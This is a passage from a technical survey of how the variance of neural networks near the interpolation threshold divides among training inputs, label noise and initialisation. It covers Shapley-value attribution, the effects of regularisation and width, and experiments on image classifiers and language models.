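Label noise has a share only in the three orders that put L before S, because every term that contains L also contains S. Its share is never the largest in this example, but that ranking is less robust than the dependence on order. V_SL and V_SLI are proportional to σ², so with enough label noise they would exceed all the other terms.

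The ranking of training inputs and initialisation does not survive a change of order. Whichever of the two comes earlier always has the larger share, usually by a wide margin. A fairer comparison puts each of them in the same position:

| Position in the order | Training inputs (S) | Initialisation (I) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 79% |
| Second, after label noise | 64% | 63% |
| Last | 10% | 9% |

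The training inputs contribute slightly more variance than initialisation each time. Nearly all of the 12-point gap in the top row is V_SL, which would disappear if the labels were clean. Without V_SL, the two sources contribute almost equally, and their order can reverse in a different model. In the tanh example from Adlam and Pennington's theorem, with p = 1.1n, the main effect of initialisation was nearly twice that of the training inputs.

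Label noise and initialisation therefore dominate the variance of this network only in orders that put initialisation before the training inputs. Whatever the order, clean labels and an infinite ensemble would together remove 90 per cent of the variance, and averaging over training sets with a single first layer would remove 91 per cent.

### Averaging over the orders

Averaging each source's share over the six orders gives 48 per cent for the training inputs, 41 per cent for initialisation and 11 per cent for label noise. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members.

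Owen gives an example with three people, A, B and C. Each can earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C earn 10 million, B and C earn 11 million, and all three earn 15 million. If they join the team one at a time, A adds 4 million by joining first, 5 million by joining second after B, 6 million by joining second after C, and 4 million by joining last. A joins first in two of the six possible orders and last in another two, so A's average contribution is 27/6 = 4.5 million. The same calculation gives averages of 5 million for B and 5.5 million for C.

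In a variance decomposition, the sources are the team, and the earnings of a group of sources are the variance it explains. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, cite a theorem that Owen had proved in 2014: if the sources are independent, the Shapley value is the equal split of every interaction that Adlam and Pennington's subset-sum relation rules out. The training inputs, for example, receive

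V_S + V_SI/2 + V_SL/2 + V_SLI/3 = 0.145 + 0.396 + 0.085 + 0.079 = 0.705,

which is 48 per cent of 1.474.

Sensitivity analysts adopted Shapley values because main effects and total effects do not work well as shares of the variance. Shapley values always add up to 100 per cent of it, but Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, point out that neither main effects nor total effects need do so. They add that analysts often report both because neither deals adequately with interactions. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) states that the main effects of individual variables add up to at most the total variance, and their total effects to at least that much. In Lin and Dobriban's network, the main effects add up to 19 per cent of the variance and the total effects to 197 per cent.

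### What the Shapley value assumes

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who would add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- A member who never adds anything receives nothing.
- If one adds two sets of earnings together, the shares add up as well.

The last condition suits this problem because a model's variance is an average over test points, and the condition ensures that one can calculate the shares at each test point and then average them.

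The conditions are not based on any property of neural networks. Equal division of V_SI follows from treating inputs and initialisation alike, and someone with a reason to treat them differently need not accept it. Rocks and Mehta, for instance, regard the first layer as part of the model, so on their view it should not be counted among the sources that share the variance.

The result also depends on how one lists the sources, even though the networks and their predictions stay the same. If inputs and label noise count as one source, the training set, it receives 56 per cent and initialisation 44. If they count separately, they receive 59 per cent together and initialisation 41. Listing every training input as a separate source would tend to lower initialisation's share further, because its interactions would be divided among more sources.

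The Shapley value has an advantage over the symmetric decomposition when the sources are dependent, since Owen and Prieur show that it is never negative. But it can then give credit to a source that the output does not use. In one of their examples, the output equals one variable, yet a second variable that has correlation ρ with it receives a share of ρ²/2. Label errors that depend on the input could shift credit between S and L in the same way.

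A more practical drawback of the Shapley value is that it does not show how much variance a remedy would remove. Initialisation has a Shapley share of 41 per cent, but an infinite ensemble would remove 79 per cent of this network's variance. In another network with the same Shapley shares but no interactions, an infinite ensemble would remove only 41 per cent of the variance, and averaging over training sets would remove 59 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in this network.

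## How noise, regularisation and distance from the threshold change the answer

d'Ascoli and colleagues explained a peak, but people often repeat their claim as one about overparameterised models in general, most of which are far from any peak. To find out how far it extends, we can keep their order of averaging (label noise, then initialisation, then training inputs) and change one condition at a time. In this order, the claim holds if label noise and initialisation together account for more than half of the variance. In Lin and Dobriban's linear network at the threshold, with label noise σ = 0.3 and ridge penalty λ = 0.01, they account for 90 per cent.

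### Wider networks

If the network gets wider while the training set stays the same, the sampling variance, which comes from the training inputs, stays constant. The variances from label noise and initialisation each approach a limit, and d'Ascoli and colleagues find that the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to p/n. The limit for initialisation is zero, so at some width the sampling variance must exceed the initialisation variance.

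At the threshold, the linear network had 1,250 input dimensions, 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 training examples. Training it on 250 examples instead raises d/n to 5 and p/n to 4. By the formulas of Lin and Dobriban, the total variance then falls from 1.474 to 0.255, of which the training inputs account for 62 per cent, initialisation for 26 and label noise for 12. With the same order of averaging as before, initialisation and label noise no longer dominate the variance.

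Shrinking the training set gives the network more parameters per example but also fewer examples per input dimension. We can isolate the effect of width by fixing d/n at 5 and varying only p.

| p/n | Total variance | Training inputs | Initialisation | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.16 | 3% | 87% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
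| 5 | 0.18 | 88% | 0% | 12% |

The variance from the training inputs is between 0.13 and 0.16 in every row. Their share rises because the initialisation variance falls from 3.62 to zero. It reaches zero only because this network's first layer is orthogonal, and with a Gaussian first layer it would approach zero without reaching it. In the tanh example from Adlam and Pennington's theorem, where n = d, the training inputs start to contribute more variance than initialisation at about p = 4n if the labels are clean.

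Below the threshold, distance does not have this effect. In the same tanh example with clean labels, initialisation accounts for 91 per cent of the variance at p = n/2, because a small number of random hidden units can represent only part of the target, and which part depends on the units drawn.

In an infinitely wide network, only two terms of the variance remain: V_S, from the training inputs alone, and V_SL, their interaction with label noise. The two are closely related. If B is the bias and A′ is the factor by which an infinite ensemble amplifies label noise, then

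V_S = A′B and V_SL = A′σ².

In the wide limit, label noise contributes more variance than the training inputs exactly when σ² is larger than the bias. This follows from the formulas that Atanasov and colleagues derive for linear random features with any input covariance, and the values in Adlam and Pennington's nonlinear example also fit it.

The rule gives different answers in the three models. In the linear network with d/n = 5, the bias is about 0.64 and σ² is only 0.09, so the training inputs dominate. In the tanh example, the bias is 0.057, so label noise of variance 0.1 would produce 64 per cent of the variance at infinite width. In the main setting of d'Ascoli and colleagues, the label noise has the same variance as the signal, and the bias cannot exceed that variance. Their claim therefore holds at any width in that setting, but in very wide networks it holds because of label noise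 alone.

### Noisier and cleaner labels

At the threshold, whether label noise or initialisation contributes more variance depends on the amount of label noise. In the linear network, label noise contributes a variance of 4.52σ², while the other terms do not depend on σ.

| Label noise σ | Total variance | Training inputs | Initialisation | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
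| 0.3 | 1.47 | 10% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| 1 | 5.59 | 3% | 17% | 81% |

The first row still has a peak because the interaction between training inputs and initialisation diverges even without label noise. Label noise accounts for more than half of the variance once σ² exceeds 0.24, a quarter of the signal variance. The training inputs alone never account for more than 14 per cent, so at the threshold the claim holds for any amount of noise.

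Noisier labels also make the claim depend less on whether the training inputs or the initialisation are averaged over first. With the inputs first, label noise and initialisation would still account for 83 per cent of the variance at σ = 1, compared with 36 per cent at σ = 0.3.

Away from the threshold, label noise and initialisation can dominate the variance if the noise is large enough. With d/n = 5 and p/n = 4, they together account for more than half of the variance once σ² exceeds 0.28, and for 71 per cent at σ = 1. This matters when comparing the papers, because the noise variance is usually 9 per cent of the signal variance in Lin and Dobriban's paper, but 100 per cent in the main decomposition of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

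### Stronger regularisation

The peak depends on a very small ridge penalty, which few people would choose if they were trying to minimise test error. The factor A by which a single linear network amplifies label noise simplifies to

A = ½[(1 + p/n + λ)/R − 1], where R = √((p/n + λ − 1)² + 4λ).

At p = n, the amplification is approximately 1/(2√λ) − ½ when λ is small, so cutting the penalty λ by a factor of 100 multiplies it by about ten. The initialisation variance grows along with the noise variance, because the same factor applies to the part of the target that the network misses.

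Lin and Dobriban prove that the penalty with the lowest test error is

λ* = (d/n)(1 − p/d + σ²).

The bracket adds the two terms that act as noise, which are the fraction of the target that the hidden units miss and the label noise. At the threshold, with d/n = 1.25, λ* is 1.25 × (0.2 + 0.09) = 0.3625. In the next table, the network stays at its threshold and only the penalty changes.

| Penalty λ | Total variance | Training inputs | Initialisation | Label noise | Test error |
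|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.47 | 10% | 63% | 28% | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 27% | 52% | 21% | 0.66 |
| 0.3625 (optimal) | 0.25 | 41% | 43% | 16% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 51% | 37% | 12% | 0.61 |

At the optimal penalty, the total variance is 0.247, about a sixth of its earlier value. Most of the reduction comes from V_SI, the interaction between training inputs and initialisation, which falls from 0.792 to 0.058. The three-way interaction V_SLI falls from 0.236 to 0.010. V_S falls only from 0.145 to 0.101 and becomes the largest variance term. The penalty also raises the bias from 0.076 to 0.311.

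The training inputs still do not dominate in the order that d'Ascoli and colleagues use, because initialisation contributes V_I + V_SI = 0.106, slightly more than V_S. Label noise and initialisation together account for 59 per cent of the variance, so the claim holds, but by a much smaller margin. In this example it fails only when the penalty is well above its optimal value.

The answer still depends on the order of averaging, though. Averaging over the training inputs before the initialisation attributes 64 per cent of the variance to the inputs at the optimal penalty, the same as at λ = 0.01. But the interaction V_SI, whose attribution depends on the order, has fallen from 54 to 23 per cent of the variance, so the order matters less.

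Far from the threshold, the penalty has little effect on each source's share of the variance, because there is no near-singular matrix for it to correct. With d/n = 5 and p/n = 4, the optimal penalty of 1.45 halves the total variance to 0.120. Training inputs account for 66 per cent of that, initialisation for 23 and label noise for 10, close to the shares at λ = 0.01.

Optimal regularisation also moves the peak in variance away from the interpolation threshold. Lin and Dobriban prove that test error then never rises as the network widens. For a fixed p/d, the variance from label noise peaks at d/n = 1/(1 + σ²), whatever the value of p. With σ = 0.3, the peak is at d/n = 0.92. In a network with p/d = 0.8, this corresponds to p = 0.73n, where the network still has fewer parameters than examples.

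Regularisation cannot fully replace averaging over first layers. Lin and Dobriban show that, for Gaussian inputs, ridge regression with the optimal penalty is asymptotically the best of all methods that receive the inputs only through one first layer. Its test error at the threshold is 0.56, but an infinite ensemble with λ = 0.01 reaches 0.39 because it also uses input directions that any one first layer discards. d'Ascoli and colleagues found the same pattern in their nonlinear model, where an infinite ensemble with λ = 10⁻⁵ always outperformed a single model with the best of 50 penalties when n = d and the noise was a tenth the size of the signal.

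### Correlated inputs

All the results so far assume independent input coordinates, which real data rarely have. Lin and Dobriban tested correlated inputs in simulations, giving coordinates i and j a correlation of ρ^|i−j|, so that distant coordinates are nearly independent. They used 150 training examples, p/d = 0.8 and σ = 0.3.

The interactions still dominated the variance at the threshold, but the largest one depended on ρ. With ρ = 0.5, it was V_SI, as it is for independent inputs. With ρ = 0.9, the largest terms were V_SL and V_SLI, which both involve label noise. Under d'Ascoli and colleagues' ordering, label noise therefore replaces initialisation as the largest source of variance, and their claim that the two together dominate still holds.

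Lin and Dobriban also reduced the penalty from 0.01 to 0.001 when they raised the correlation, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. But a smaller penalty should raise V_SI and V_SLI by similar factors, so it does not explain why their ranking changed. Lin and Dobriban conjecture that correlation implicitly changes the signal-to-noise ratio.

The formulas of Atanasov and colleagues support this conjecture and let us calculate the size of the effect. Just below the threshold, without a penalty, the test error is

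[M + (p/n)σ²]/(1 − p/n),

where M is the variance of the part of the target that the hidden units would miss even with unlimited data. At the threshold, the signal and the label noise therefore contribute to the peak in the ratio M to σ². When inputs are correlated, the directions that the hidden units retain help to predict those they discard, so M is smaller. For the correlations that Lin and Dobriban used, M = κp/d, where κ is the positive solution of

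κ² + 2κ(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) = (d/p)² − 1.

| Correlation ρ | Missed signal M | Label noise σ² | Share of the peak from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.09 | 79% |

M is larger than σ² at ρ = 0.5 and much smaller at ρ = 0.9, which matches the change in the simulations. The label noise has the same variance in every row, but its share grows because the hidden units miss less of the signal.

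Plain regression can behave similarly. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) studies inputs that vary much more along one direction than along the others. If the target is a linear function of the inputs, label noise adds exactly the same error as it does for isotropic inputs, σ²/(d/n − 1) when d > n. The strong direction changes only the error from the signal, and the size of that change depends on how closely the target aligns with the direction. The strong direction can therefore change label noise's share of the total error without changing how much error the noise adds.

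### When initialisation matters far above the threshold

For independent inputs, the training inputs overtook initialisation as a source of variance at three or four times the threshold. With other data, reaching that point can require a far wider network. Atanasov and colleagues consider linear random features with clean labels and inputs whose variance along the k-th strongest direction falls as k^(−α), with α greater than 1. In this setting, how soon initialisation loses its importance depends on the target.

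If the target relies heavily on the weak directions, the error from initialisation and the rest of the test error shrink at the same rate as n grows. Initialisation then accounts for more than half of the error only up to a fixed multiple of the threshold, roughly p = 2n. If the target relies mostly on the strong directions, an infinitely wide network learns it very quickly. For the smoothest targets, up to constant factors,

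error of the infinitely wide network ≈ n^(−2α),

added error from initialisation ≈ n^(1−α)/p.

The error from initialisation equals the rest of the error when the number of hidden units, p, is about n^(1+α), where n is the number of training examples. With α = 2 and 100 training examples, the threshold is at 100 hidden units, but initialisation remains the larger source of error until the network has about a million. The error it adds still falls as 1/p, as d'Ascoli and colleagues found, but it remains larger for so long because the rest of the error is tiny.

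Atanasov and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 input dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, averaging over 20 training sets and 20 first layers. They chose a penalty large enough to remove the peak at p = n. Most of the error was still variance that averaging over first layers could remove, once the number of training examples passed a certain point below the number of hidden units. Initialisation can therefore dominate without a peak, and the claim can hold in strongly overparameterised models. As at the threshold, this variance is V_I + V_SI, and whether it counts as initialisation variance still depends on the order of averaging.

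Depth also increases the effect of initialisation. In the ridgeless, overparameterised case, initialisation variance is proportional to the number of frozen random layers the inputs pass through, provided the layers have equal width and independent weights.

The initialisation variance does not always vanish in wide networks. Atanasov and colleagues consider first-layer weights with a covariance whose eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank k. If the eigenvalues fall faster than 1/k, a few directions carry most of the first layer's output, and adding hidden units adds few useful directions. V_I + V_SI then levels off at a positive value as the width grows. Most standard initialisations use independent weights, so this limits the theorem but is probably not a problem in practice.

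### Stochastic gradient descent

Every calculation above uses the exact solution of ridge regression. Most practitioners instead train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one example or a small batch at a time. d'Ascoli and colleagues leave out the noise from this sampling, but they say it can matter a great deal outside the lazy regime.

Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021), in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, treat stochastic gradients as a further source of randomness. Their algorithm goes through the training set once, updates the output weights after each example and then averages the weights from all the steps. They prove an upper bound on the bias that falls steadily as p/n grows, and an upper bound on the variance that rises and then falls, which is consistent with double descent. They also show that SGD with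 a constant step size has the same convergence rate as the exact ridgeless solution.

These results suggest that the peak does not depend on solving the regression exactly. But we cannot use them to rank the sources of variance, because Liu, Suykens and Cevher only partly separate those sources, and an upper bound on a term does not give its share of the variance.

In this algorithm, the starting weights, the sequence of training examples and their labels determine every update, so S, L and I still determine the predictor and the stochastic gradients require no additional random draw. A fourth source of randomness appears only when training reuses the examples in random batches. The symmetric decomposition then has 15 terms instead of seven, and there are 24 possible orders of averaging.

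### What recent theory calls variance

Some recent work attributes all the variance to label noise, usually because it defines variance that way. *The φ Curve* (2025), which studies how the size of the fitted weights relates to test error in random features models, averages only over label noise to separate bias from variance. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), in which one model learns from the predictions of another, likewise calls the terms that depend on label noise "variance" and the rest "bias". This is the convention of Mei and Montanari. Neither paper gives evidence against a contribution from the training inputs or the initialisation.

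In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) extend this kind of split to networks that change their features during training. They divide the possible changes in the training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", where it does not. Label noise in the reservoir has no effect on test predictions, so the only remaining variance term comes from label noise in the signal channel. The term they call bias still includes differences due to the training inputs and the starting weights.

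Their split is also harder to interpret as a share of the variance than the split for random features. A random features model's predictions are linear in the labels, so the noise term contains the whole effect of redrawing the label noise. In a network that learns its features, redrawing the label noise also changes the path of training, which changes the division between the signal channel and the reservoir.

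## What experiments on trained networks show

The formulas for random features do not apply to networks that learn their features, but the symmetric decomposition is still defined for them. Each of its terms depends only on averages of predictions, so one can estimate it for any network by training many copies and comparing their outputs. Which terms one can estimate depends on what differed between the copies. If every copy was trained on the same images, for example, one cannot estimate how much the choice of images affects the variance.

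### Sampling and optimisation across widths

In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues split the variance of trained networks into components, two years before the dispute began. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on tasks including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They made new training sets by bootstrapping, or drawing n examples from the original set with replacement. At each width, they combined 10 draws of the training set with 10 random seeds, giving 100 networks. A seed fixes the starting weights and any other random choices in training.

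They define two terms. If D is the training set, and I now covers everything the seed determines, then

"sampling" variance = Var_D(E_I[ŷ]) = V_S + V_L + V_SL,

"optimization" variance = E_D[Var_I(ŷ)] = V_I + V_SI + V_LI + V_SLI.

Every interaction between the training set and the seed therefore counts as optimisation variance, including V_SI and V_SLI, the two terms that produce the peak in random-feature models.

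On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, optimisation variance was substantial in narrow networks and fell steadily with width once the networks were overparameterised. Sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. In wide networks the total variance was much lower, and most of it was sampling variance.

Far beyond the interpolation threshold, the training set contributed more variance to these wide networks than the seed did, regardless of the order of averaging. Averaging over seeds first gives the training set its smallest possible share of the variance, and that share was still more than half.

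This does not contradict d'Ascoli and colleagues, who count label noise separately from the training inputs. A bootstrap draw changes the images and their labels together, so bootstrapping cannot separate V_S from V_SL. It also only approximates drawing fresh data. Each bootstrap set contains about 63 per cent of the original examples, some more than once, and any two sets share about 40 per cent of the originals.

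Neal and colleagues found that total variance also fell as width grew when they trained on only 100 MNIST images, although they had to tune the step size separately for each width. The decline persisted when they replaced stochastic gradient descent with full-batch gradient descent, so noise from small batches does not explain it. In a regression task with 80 noisy points from a sine wave, they plotted the 100 learned functions at each width. The curves from networks with 10,000 hidden units were much more alike than those from networks with 15.

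A theorem shows that the variance from initialisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of parameters, provided the network's output is not too sensitive to its weights. The proof assumes that training always reaches the same values for the few combinations of weights that matter to the task, whatever the starting point. That may be reasonable for very wide networks, but it fails for random-feature models at the interpolation threshold, where the fitted weights depend heavily on which features the starting weights provide. The theorem therefore helps to explain the decline in variance but does little to explain the peak.

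### Variance that rises and then falls

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured total variance in larger networks. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves and trained a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, on each half. Half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over test images, is an unbiased estimate of the variance. They used three random splits, and so six networks, for each network width. The widths ranged from an eighth to four times that of the usual ResNet34 for this dataset.

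As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a single peak and then fell. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and with cross-entropy instead of squared error. When they estimated the variance separately on two parts of the data, the results differed by about 3 per cent, so the estimate is fairly precise.

The variance peak usually did not produce a peak in test error, because the bias was much larger and fell throughout. When Yang and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels with random classes, the variance grew and the test error showed double descent. This explains why experimenters often have to add label noise to see double descent in modern networks. The variance may peak without added noise, but the test error peaks only if the variance is large enough to outweigh the fall in bias.

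In the random features model, subtracting the variance with clean labels from the variance with noisy labels gives V_SL + V_SLI, which is the noise variance of d'Ascoli and colleagues. The subtraction is less exact for a ResNet, because random replacement labels weaken the average signal as well as adding noise, and they may change which features the network learns. The experiment is still good evidence that label noise raises the peak in trained networks.

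It cannot show what else contributes to the peak, since Yang and colleagues did not separate the effect of initialisation from that of the data. Their own theory illustrates the difficulty. They analyse a two-layer linear network with a random first layer, clean labels and far more training examples than input dimensions or hidden units. With a very small penalty, its variance is

(p/d)(1 − p/d),

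which rises to a maximum at p = d/2 and then falls. The training inputs contribute nothing here, because there are so many of them that every training set gives the same answer. The formula is exactly V_I, the main effect of initialisation, for a network with unlimited data. A variance curve can therefore rise and fall without any interaction, and a long way from the interpolation threshold. The shape of the curve in ResNets does not tell us which source produced it.

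Lin and Dobriban tested the predictions for their two-layer orthogonal networks on a dataset of superconducting materials. The test shows whether the predictions hold for realistic inputs. Because the first layer of these networks stays fixed, it cannot show whether the attribution of variance would still hold if that layer were trained.

### Training every combination

Attributing a trained network's variance to its sources requires a crossed design, in which researchers draw several sets of training inputs, several sets of label noise and several seeds, then train a network on every combination. Ten of each would require 1,000 networks at each width. Training 1,000 networks that share no inputs, noise or seeds would estimate the total variance accurately but could not separate its parts, because detecting an interaction requires comparing runs that share some sources and differ in others.

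The smallest version trains eight networks, one for each combination of two sets of inputs, two sets of label noise and two seeds. To find V_SLI, we measure how much the prediction at a test point changes when we swap one set of label noise for the other, then how much that change differs between the two sets of inputs, and then how much that difference varies between the two seeds. This cancels the main effects and two-way interactions. The mean square of what remains, over many repetitions and test points, is 8V_SLI. Similar comparisons give the other six terms.

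The average of ten seeds still contains a tenth of the variance from seeds, so a calculation that doesn't correct for this counts some initialisation variance as sampling variance. Label noise is a bigger problem, because most photographs in a dataset have only one label. To redraw the noise while keeping the same images, experimenters have to introduce label errors of their own, so their results describe artificial noise.

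In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) ran a large crossed experiment that varied the training set and the initialisation. With clean labels, these were the only sources of variance, because they used full-batch gradient descent, which has no random batches. For each setting, they trained networks on all 400 combinations of 20 training sets and 20 initialisations. The 1,800 settings covered 15 training-set sizes from 30 to 10,000, six widths from 30 to about 2,150, five output scales and four target functions.

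The targets were polynomials of degree one to four that depend on a single direction in a ten-dimensional input space. A large output scale again gives lazy training, and a small one gives what Atanasov and colleagues call "rich" training, in which the features change a great deal.

The researchers conclude that most of the variance came from initialisation, most clearly in lazy networks with large training sets. The crossed design lets us separate the main effect of initialisation, V_I, from its interaction with the training data, V_DI. In that regime, averaging over initialisations removed much of the error, but averaging over training sets removed little. Either kind of averaging would have reduced V_DI, so V_DI must have been small, and V_I must account for most of the variance.

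This pattern differs from the one at the interpolation threshold of the random features model, where V_I is modest and the interactions dominate. The two results do not conflict, because Atanasov and colleagues report their split for networks of width 1,000, which have about a million parameters, and used at most 10,000 examples. The split therefore describes networks far beyond the threshold and does not show what happens at the peak.

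### How width, data and feature learning change the balance

Neal and colleagues found that the training set dominates the variance of wide networks, while Atanasov and colleagues found that initialisation does. The amount of data relative to the difficulty of the task can explain the difference. Fluctuations between initialisations contribute an error of about 1/width. This is a larger share of the total when an infinitely wide network trained on the same data would have less error.

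For the polynomial targets, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as n⁻² with training-set size n, so it soon drops below 1/width. Atanasov and colleagues measured the training-set size at which initialisation variance reaches half of the total error, and found that it grows only as the square root of the width, so a network 100 times wider reaches that point with ten times as much data. For a harder task, on which the infinitely wide network's error falls as n^(−β) with β below 2, they expect that training-set size to be about width^(1/β). Image classification with a one-hidden-layer network is hard in this sense because much of the error remains however wide the network is, so the training set can dominate the variance.

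Feature learning reduced the variance from initialisation at every training-set size and increased the amount of data at which that variance became dominant. For an intermediate range of training-set sizes, rich networks, which learn features, had a lower error than the infinitely wide lazy network, and ensembling helped them less. With enough data, initialisation variance dominated in rich networks too, and ensembling then improved them as well.

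Atanasov and colleagues checked these trends on CIFAR-10 with residual networks trained to distinguish animals from vehicles. They used training sets of 512 to 32,768 images, with five training sets at each size and 20 networks per training set. Rich networks again did better than lazy ones, and lazy networks gained more from ensembling. Each network had its own random starting weights and order of training images, so the gain from ensembling combines the effects of initialisation, data order and their interactions with the training set.

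### Repeated runs on one training set

Most measurements of variance in practical networks keep the training set fixed and change only the seed. In the largest such study, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training set), with 60,000 runs for each duration. He also trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

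After 64 epochs the networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy, but the best run scored 1.4 percentage points above the worst. To test whether the higher-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so most of the variation was luck with particular test images.

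If there are m test images, the variance of measured accuracy is approximately

variance of true accuracy + (average variance for a single image)/m,

where true accuracy means accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan uses this relation to estimate the first term.

| Training | Standard deviation of measured accuracy | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
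| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.033 points |
| ImageNet | 0.118 points | 0.034 points |

Fully trained networks have almost the same true accuracy whatever their seed. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) replicates this with 10,000 runs at each of several settings, and finds that true accuracy has at least five times less variance than measured accuracy.

The seed contributes substantial variance in predictions, which is the variance at issue in the dispute over double descent. Predictions differed a great deal between Jordan's runs, and only 36 per cent of the networks classified one test image correctly. His figures imply that, for about 4 per cent of test images, one of two randomly chosen networks is right and the other wrong, which is a large share beside an average error rate of 5.6 per cent. The networks make different mistakes but about the same number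 of them, as do the random features models that Mei and Montanari analysed.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared single CIFAR-10 networks with ensembles of ten, using 100 training runs. Two single networks disagreed on 10.7 per cent of test images, and two ensembles on 2.9 per cent. If averaging K networks divides the variance by K, and disagreement is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, disagreement should fall by a factor of √10, to about 3.4 per cent, close to the measured figure.

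Jordan also found that networks trained with different seeds can have equal accuracy on familiar images but differ on unfamiliar ones. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points, more than seven times that on ordinary ImageNet images.

Another of his comparisons shows that networks with the same average accuracy can differ in variance. Removing 80 per cent of the training images and removing data augmentation (random flips, shifts and cut-outs) each reduced average accuracy to 87.5 per cent. The networks trained without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance in accuracy between runs as those trained on fewer images, and large ensembles of them were more accurate, at 91.2 per cent compared with 89.8 per cent.

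### When the starting weights stop mattering individually

A single seed often controls initialisation, data order and data augmentation together. Jordan gave each its own seed, then varied one while fixing the other two, with 4,000 runs per comparison. When networks were trained for one epoch, varying any one source produced 25 to 40 per cent less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, any one source produced about as much variance as all three. Varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three, and the other two sources gave similar results.

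Taken at face value, this result means that all of the variance comes from the three-way interaction, so none of it can be attributed to any one source. If varying initialisation alone produces the full variance when the other two sources are fixed, then those two explain none of it without initialisation. The same argument applies to each pair. The product of three fair coin flips, each scored +1 or −1, behaves the same way.

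Training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Summers and Dinneen had shown this earlier, and Jordan repeated the test by multiplying one randomly chosen starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, networks that shared the same data order and differed only in that starting weight disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images, almost as many as the 5.19 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds.

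Earlier attempts to rank these sources gave inconsistent results. According to Jordan, one group found that data order mattered less than initialisation when the learning rate was low, and another found that it mattered more. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initialisation made predictions more consistent, while fixing the data order had no effect. Jordan's results suggest that training duration partly explains the inconsistency, since the sources have separate effects only in short training runs.

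The symmetric decomposition is harder to apply to trained networks than to random features models, where the first layer alone determines the features. Atanasov and colleagues trained networks with small steps and no random batches, and the starting weights still had a large main effect. But after a long run of stochastic gradient descent at a high learning rate, we may be able to infer almost nothing about the final predictions from the starting weights. In that case, "variance between runs" is a more accurate term than "variance from initialisation".

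Data order contributes to this run-to-run variance rather than to sampling variance. Jordan trained all his networks on the same 50,000 images, so reordering the images did not change the available information the way drawing a new training set would have. His experiments measure the part of the variance that ensembling can remove on one dataset. They do not bound V_S or the effect of label noise that all runs share.

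### Language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the same kind of evidence for language models. They extended Pythia, a family of openly available models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model trained on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. The seeds changed the starting weights and also how the training software shuffled documents and packed them into sequences. Different runs therefore saw differently composed sequences, but all of the text came from the same collection.

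Scores on multiple-choice tests were generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 models were clear outliers. Both had 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. As with image classifiers, individual answers were less consistent than overall scores. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between seeds reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

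These comparisons change initialisation and batch composition together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. They also do not measure sampling variance, which would require training on a different collection of text. The models have far fewer parameters than training tokens and are trained on most of the text about once. They are far from fitting their training data exactly, so their variance is unlikely to resemble the variance at the interpolation threshold.

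*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines a case closer to the overparameterised regime, in which text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. Its models train repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With suitable regularisation, the loss of a single model fell as a power law in the number of parameters, which makes it possible to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. Ensembles of independently trained models approached a significantly lower limit. The baseline needed 5.17 times as much data to match the loss of the best recipe, which combined larger models with larger ensembles.

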